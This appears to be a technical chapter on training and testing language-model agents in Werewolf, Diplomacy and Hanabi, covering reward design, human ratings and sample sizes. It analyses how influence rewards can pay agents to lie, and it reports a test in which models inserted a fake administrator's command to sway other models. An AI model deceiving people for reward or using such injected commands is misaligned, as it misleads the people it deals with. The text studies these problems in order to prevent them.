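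Rules about actions have a similar weakness. In the same game, the human werewolves attacked one of their own on the first night. The Witch saved him, as the labelling rule encourages, and then sided with him when he claimed to be the Seer. Ye and colleagues defend the rule because the Witch can't tell a real victim from a staged one, and saving is usually safer. But a Witch who always saves the first victim is predictable, and opponents who play her regularly could use the trick every game.

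### When persuasion pays better than truth

An influence reward scores a message by how much it changes what other players do, whether or not the message is true. Suppose a villager correctly suspects Player 4. The villager can point out that Player 4 has changed their story, which moves one vote, or falsely claim to be the Seer and to have checked Player 4, which moves four. If the reward counts the votes moved, the lie gets four times as much reward. A reward for correct role guesses doesn't discourage the lie, because the villager's guess is right in both cases.

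A false claim is a legitimate move in Werewolf, but rewarding such claims thousands of times raises concerns about what the agent learns. El and Zou saw misleading claims increase in most of their tests when they trained models on a simulated audience's choices, and a vote is the same kind of choice. The Minion task is more concerning because the agent is rewarded for getting the group to vote out someone it knows is innocent.

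Zhang and colleagues recognise this risk, warning that a reward for agreement may teach conformity and that a reward for finishing a task may teach an agent to dominate the discussion or hide its doubts. They propose checking whether the agent understands the situation, whether its message has the intended effect, and whether that effect serves an appropriate common goal. For agents used outside games, they suggest limiting rewards for influence by truthfulness, consent, the user's autonomy and openness about uncertainty. They also want tests to check whether the evidence justified a change of mind and whether the change was good for the person.

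The three checks alone would allow the villager's lie, because the villager understands the situation, gets the intended effect and helps the right side. Truthfulness has to be a separate limit, which the paper's training reward lacks. The reward's penalty for leaks protects a team's secrets, so it discourages some true statements but doesn't discourage false ones.

Ye and colleagues compare MaKTO's deception to bluffing in poker and say it should stay within games. They plan to release the model under a research-only licence, which can restrict who uses it but doesn't change what it has learned.

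Truthfulness is unusually easy to check in a game. The program records what each player saw, so it can compare a claim such as "I checked Player 4" with that record. A developer can then set the rule on lying for each role and count every false statement, including those the game allows. That count shows whether the agent is lying more often as training goes on.

### Choosing which events to reward

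Before training on an event, a developer can check the following points:

1. **The turn could have affected the event.** A speech can change the next vote, but it can't change who died the night before.
2. **There is a comparison without the turn.** Polling the players before and after a message is better than counting the final votes. A neutral message in some games would show how much opinions shift when any message arrives.
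3. **Good labels go with better results.** Within each role, the agent should win more often after turns with good labels than after turns with bad ones. If it doesn't, the label is noise or points the wrong way.
4. **The cheapest way to earn the reward is acceptable.** An agent might name every player as a suspect, agree with everyone, write longer speeches or invent evidence. The developer can write a few such replies by hand and see what they would earn.
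5. **The label allows for what the agent knew.** A reasonable vote against an innocent player should cost less than a vote that ignores clear evidence.
6. **Opponents can't exploit the habit that the reward teaches.** A rule that is right on average can become a weakness if the agent follows it every time.
7. **A separate check covers truth.** Votes measure what other players believed, and only the game's record shows whether they had good reason to believe it.
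8. **Some measure stays out of the reward entirely.** If wins are the test, the reward shouldn't include events that amount to winning. Unfamiliar teammates make the test harder to pass through habits that only copies of the agent share.

Role guesses are a sensible first event to reward. They pass most of these checks, since the true roles are known and a guess doesn't depend on anyone else's reaction. Rewarding changes in votes is riskier, and a developer should add it only once the agent's guesses are good and the check on false statements is working.

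## Testing the agent on both counts

Rising scores during training show only that the agent is doing better with its training partners, on the measure it trained on. The developer needs a separate test to find out whether it also wins against strangers and whether people like playing with it. A workable plan has six steps:

1. Before the first test game, write down the rules, roles, opponents, number of games, one game measure and one human measure. If the developer picks from 20 measures afterwards, chance alone will make about one of them look significant.
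2. Have the agent play with copies of itself, then with models it has never met, then with people.
3. Report the game score and the human measure separately.
4. Test agents from several training settings and plot them as a front.
5. Use a judge that took no part in the training.
6. Read samples of the conversations.

### Copies, unfamiliar models and people

Games with copies show whether the agent has learned the game at all. Unfamiliar models expose habits that only copies share, and people expose habits that only programs share. Hanabi, the card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, shows how far scores can fall along the way. Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected published results for two-player games, where the maximum score is 25. These three agents all learned by reinforcement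 learning:

| Agent | With a copy | With unfamiliar agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | Not reported |
| SAD+AUX, which also learned to predict whether its own cards were playable | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play, designed to avoid private conventions | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

SAD fails when paired with a new partner. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports the same failure for two earlier learning methods, whose agents scored barely above zero when paired with agents from other training runs. SAD+AUX passes that test but still does badly with people, so testing with unfamiliar models can't replace testing with people. The figures come from separate papers with different test conditions, so small gaps between them are meaningless. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that pairs of people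 on a Hanabi website average 17 points.

Every tested agent should face the same opponents. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each tested language model play 20 games as France against six copies of one small model, Devstral-Small. Assigning the same country every time removes the luck of drawing a strong one, but a model that does well as France against Devstral-Small may do worse as Austria against other opponents.

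Model opponents also have weaknesses that people lack. In another test, Duffy and colleagues had models play Turkey and try to win over hostile neighbours, all played by Mistral-Small. One of the six methods inserted a fake administrator's command into a message. It worked about as often as the best ordinary method and improved relations more than twice as much. An agent trained on wins against models could discover a trick like this and seem very good at diplomacy, even though the trick wouldn't work on people. The unfamiliar models should therefore come from several developers.

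Human players should know that some players are programs, but not which ones. Each person should meet at least two versions of the agent, in random order because people improve as they play.

### Two results for each agent

A combined score can hide differences between agents that matter to the developer. Duffy and colleagues recorded how the other players regarded each model, on a scale from −2 for an enemy to 2 for an ally. Players tend to turn against whoever has the largest army, so the researchers compared models at equal army size. The two highest-scoring models, o3 and Kimi-K2, scored about the same in the game, but o3 was on much better terms with the other players.

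The researchers suspected that o3 scored lower because it was less likely to attack players it had good relations with. When nobody could send messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 points with messages (p = 0.79). This is only weak evidence for their explanation, because the 2.45-point change in o3's lead is smaller than the standard error of about 2.8 implied by the two p-values. The opinions also came from copies of Devstral-Small, whose preferences may differ from people's.

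To see the trade-off, the developer plots each agent's game score against its human rating. Suppose five agents play 400 games each, and 100 people rate each agent from 1 to 7. As before, *w* is the weight on the game score, and all the numbers are invented.

| Agent | Wins | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40% | 4.7 |
| *w* = 0.25 | 47% | 5.1 |
| *w* = 0.5 | 53% | 4.9 |
| *w* = 0.75 | 52% | 4.2 |
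| *w* = 1 | 60% | 3.4 |

On these averages, the front consists of the agents with *w* at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The difference between two agents has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for wins and about 0.2 for ratings, if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. The developer can safely drop the agent at 0.75, which wins no more often than the one at 0.5 and gets a clearly lower rating. The agents at 0.25 and 0.5 are too close to tell apart on either measure.

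The best of five agents was probably also a little lucky, so the developer should test it again in new games. Two training runs with the same weight can also differ, so each setting should have at least three runs if the budget allows.

### A different judge, and some reading

The test needs a different judge from the one used in training, preferably a model from another developer, given different instructions. Because models can share biases, people should also rate some of the transcripts from before and after training. If the judge's average rating rises by 1 point and the people's by 0.2, most of the apparent gain comes from the judge's biases.

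Reading the conversations catches problems that nobody thought to measure. The developer can take 50 random conversations from each agent, then add the wins with the lowest ratings, the losses with the highest ratings and the longest conversations. Readers shouldn't know which agent each conversation came from. If none of the 50 random conversations contains a threat, the true rate could still be as high as 6% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 conversations without a threat, so the developer also needs an automatic search for any serious problem.

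### When players prefer the partner that scores no better

In 2021, Siu and colleagues published the clearest case of game scores and human preferences differing. They had 29 people play Hanabi with two programs, Other-Play and the rule-based SmartBot, whose rules were written by hand. Neither program uses language, so people could judge them only by their moves and hints. Each person played three games with each partner without knowing which was which, and the researchers balanced the order. After every game, the players rated twelve statements about the game and the partner from 1 to 7. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two partners.

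The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but the players favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions, including which partner they preferred, trusted and understood, and which was the better player. The eighth question, about mental workload, had no clear winner.

Some players preferred SmartBot even though they had done much better with Other-Play. The three people who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play all chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

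The 19 people who rated their own Hanabi experience above 5 out of 7 judged Other-Play more harshly than the other ten did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. A developer who recruits only beginners could miss how much experienced players dislike an agent. After Other-Play had ignored several hints, one player remarked, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." Players who reported little mental effort with Other-Play had often given up on cooperating, so low reported effort doesn't necessarily mean that players liked the agent.

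The study had only 29 participants, too few to show that the two partners were equally good, and a later experiment weakens part of the result. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play with two partners each, drawn from eight agents. This time, SmartBot and Other-Play got comparable ratings for teamwork. The paper presents this as agreement with the 2021 study, although players in 2021 clearly preferred SmartBot. Several learned agents of another type, Off-Belief, were among the highest rated, so people don't simply dislike agents that learn.

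The broader finding still held. Excluding an agent that moved at random, the correlation between the team's score and the person's teamwork rating was only 0.20. The players earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to care about points.

The 2025 experiment also had a button for marking a partner's last move as questionable. Of the presses that came after the agent played a card, 43% were for a card that the agent had enough information to know was unplayable. Such moves were rare when the agents played one another, so a few obvious blunders may account for much of the irritation. A developer could put the same button next to each message in a dialogue game to learn which ones people object to.

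### What each human measure misses

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by observers | Conduct that takes all the facts to see, such as a successful lie | What it was like to play with the agent |
| Ratings by fellow players | Trust, frustration and enjoyment | Lies they never discovered |
| Detection as a machine | Whether the agent's messages and moves pass for a person's | Whether anyone likes the agent |
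| Agreement with expert choices | Skill on single turns, even in a lost game | Good moves that the expert didn't choose |
| Willingness to play again | Whether people want more of the agent's company | Why they want it |

Observers need to see the hidden roles and private values but not who won, which Zhang and colleagues' raters could tell.

Fellow players can rate the agent before and after the program reveals the hidden information. If the ratings drop sharply, the agent's popularity depended on people not knowing what it had done. The ratings also need a human baseline, because an agent's average of 5 out of 7 is close to a person's if people give each other 5.2, but well below it if they give each other 6.5. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents questionnaires about AI partners, with data from 409 people in three studies. In one study, 94 people played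 two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one.

The developer has to compare how often people detect the agent with how often they would by guessing. MaKTO's human opponents did about as well as a coin toss at detecting it, but the chance level shifts if most of the players are machines, as in the later games with Cicero. An agent can also pass for human by being rude, or by claiming to be a person, which many developers would forbid. Suspicion of machines can distort other measures, such as people's ratings of the agent's honesty.

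The best measure of whether people want to play with an agent again is whether they choose to. After the paid games, the developer can offer an optional game and let people pick either the same agent or a new partner. In a competitive game, people may pick the same agent because it is easy to beat, so this measure is meaningful only alongside the win rate.

### Comparing the agent with winning players

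In Werewolf, a poor player can win because of good teammates, and a werewolf can survive by agreeing with everyone. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares language models with winning human players instead of counting wins. It uses more than 80 games from a televised Werewolf show, with 48 players.

The researchers picked decisive moments involving the most valuable player on the winning side. For each moment, the model gets the public information up to that point and chooses the best course of action from nine options. One option paraphrases what the player did, and the other eight are plausible mistakes. The questions cover working out roles, choosing a strategy, handling deception, persuading others and weighing alternatives. In two other tasks, the model votes in the player's place and names the members of the other side.

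Eight of the 15 models averaged below 50% on the speech questions, where guessing would score 11%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 72%. It picked the right persuasive statement 88% of the time, but scored only 64% on weighing alternatives and 62% on working out roles. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp led on voting, matching the human player's vote 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025, so the ranking is now less useful than the breakdown by skill, which can show that an agent persuades well but reads people badly, as a win rate can't.

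Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead deserves some caution, because the researchers also used it to write the questions and the wrong options. People checked the wrong options, but a model may still more easily recognise those it wrote itself. Choosing a good speech from a list is easier than composing one. The winning player's choice may also not have been the best available, since people sometimes win despite a mistake. A developer building a similar test could ask several experts about each moment and accept any option most of them consider sound.

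Song and colleagues also tried replacing the players' speeches with neutral summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 then scored about 7% higher on the voting and role tasks, but about 5% lower on the speech questions. The gain may mean that other players' rhetoric had been misleading the two models. Developers can test their own agent in the same way by checking whether its votes improve when it reads summaries.

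### Comparing how the agent negotiates

Researchers can also compare an agent's style with people's. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) looked for eight tactics in the messages from about 4,000 human games. The tactics are discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, paying compliments, giving personal thoughts and offering reassurance.

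Qwen3-8B, a small language model, labelled the messages. To check its labels, three of the researchers labelled 128 messages by hand. They agreed with each other reasonably well (0.678 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and the language models they tried matched the researchers' labels better than crowd workers had. Apologies and compliments were easy to identify, but personal thoughts were hard.

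All eight tactics correlated with gaining supply centres in the same year. The correlation was highest for discussing moves, at 0.24, followed by rapport at 0.20, and lowest for personal thoughts, at 0.13. Even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for less than 6% of the variation in gains. It is also unclear whether the tactics caused the gains, because a player in a strong position has more plans to discuss and more people who want to talk. It would be a mistake to reward an agent for apologies and compliments based on these figures.

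The researchers then fine-tuned three models on 18,420 human messages from phases in which the sender's position improved. The models' mix of tactics moved closer to the human mix, mostly by small amounts, but they still had difficulty with reassurance and personal thoughts. Li and colleagues did not test whether the fine-tuned models won more games. Matching the average mix is also a weak standard, because an agent could apologise as often as people do but at the wrong times.

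### What a ranking on wins leaves out

Game Arena ranks current models on results alone, in games where every player is a model. For Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used 31,472 games and a rating that separates a model's contribution in each role from the luck of drawing that role. Among the models available in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning hurt their side when they played the Seer, possibly because they drew suspicion when they shared what they knew.

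A model can rank high in one game and low in another. Gemini 3 Pro Preview also led the main chess ranking but came eighth of ten in poker, where GPT-5.2 was first.

No people play in these games, so the ranking can't show whether a person would believe the model, understand it or want it as a teammate. A werewolf that wins with a clever alibi gets the same credit as one that wins by confusing the other models with endless accusations. The ranking is useful for choosing a base model or a set of strong, unfamiliar opponents, but human preferences have to be tested separately.

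### How many games are enough

Human tests are usually small, and small tests leave wide margins. If an agent wins a share *p̂* of *n* games, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for its true win rate, with *z* = 1.96:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

MaKTO won 12 of 20 games against all-human teams. The interval for its win rate runs from about 39% to 78%, so the agent could be clearly worse than its opponents or far better. With 120 wins in 200 games, the interval would run from about 53% to 67%.

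Comparing two agents takes more games still. If both win about half the time and their true win rates differ by *d*, the number of games each agent needs is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{2d^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a 50% win rate from 55% therefore takes roughly 1,570 games per agent. A 10-point gap takes 392 and a 20-point gap takes 98. Few projects can pay for 1,570 games with people, so small differences in win rate usually have to be measured in games among models.

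These figures assume that the games are independent. If 40 people play five games each, and results within one person's games correlate at 0.25, the variance doubles and the 200 games are only as informative as 100 independent ones. Recruiting more people is then better than asking the same people to play more games.

Several design choices reduce the number of games needed. In Game Arena's poker matches, the models play every sequence of hands twice with the seats swapped, so neither side benefits from better cards. A negotiation test can likewise repeat each game with the two sides' item values swapped. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues propose playing more games between closely matched models and fewer between lopsided pairs.

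Detecting a difference in ratings between two agents usually takes fewer people than detecting a difference in win rates takes games. To detect a difference of 0.5 on a seven-point scale, when ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, an experiment needs about 140 people per agent if each person rates only one agent. If each person rates both agents and the two ratings correlate at 0.5, about 70 people are enough in total. An experiment with 70 people can therefore be large enough to show which agent people prefer but too small to show which one wins more often.

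### Symptoms, causes and remedies

Each symptom below has several possible causes, so it is worth running the check before retraining the agent. The program should log message length, silent turns, repeated phrases and false claims in every test game, separately for each role.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High self-play score but poor results with people | Private conventions, or a training partner that gives in too easily | Play with unfamiliar models and compare the rate of failed deals | Train with varied, less yielding partners, and penalise departures from human play |
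| Rising ratings with falling wins | Too much weight on approval, so the agent gives away points or secrets | Compare the value of its deals and the secrets it reveals before and after training | Lower the weight on approval or set a minimum game score |
| Longer talk | A judge that favours length, or ratings that add up over extra turns | Shorten the messages without changing their content and have the judge rate them again | Rate the whole conversation once, and change the judge or its instructions |
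| Silence | Penalties that make every message a risk, or a result that depends on one non-verbal move | See whether silence is concentrated in one role and what an ordinary message would earn | Reduce the penalties on harmless messages and reward useful information |
| Repeated phrases | A KL penalty that is too weak, or a partner that yields to repetition | Count repeats by opponent and by stage of training | Strengthen the penalty, mix in human conversations and change the partner |
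| More false claims | Lies that earn points, or a judge that can't see the facts | Compare each claim with the game's record, and simulate endings after a truthful version | Penalise each lie that the role doesn't allow by more than it can earn |
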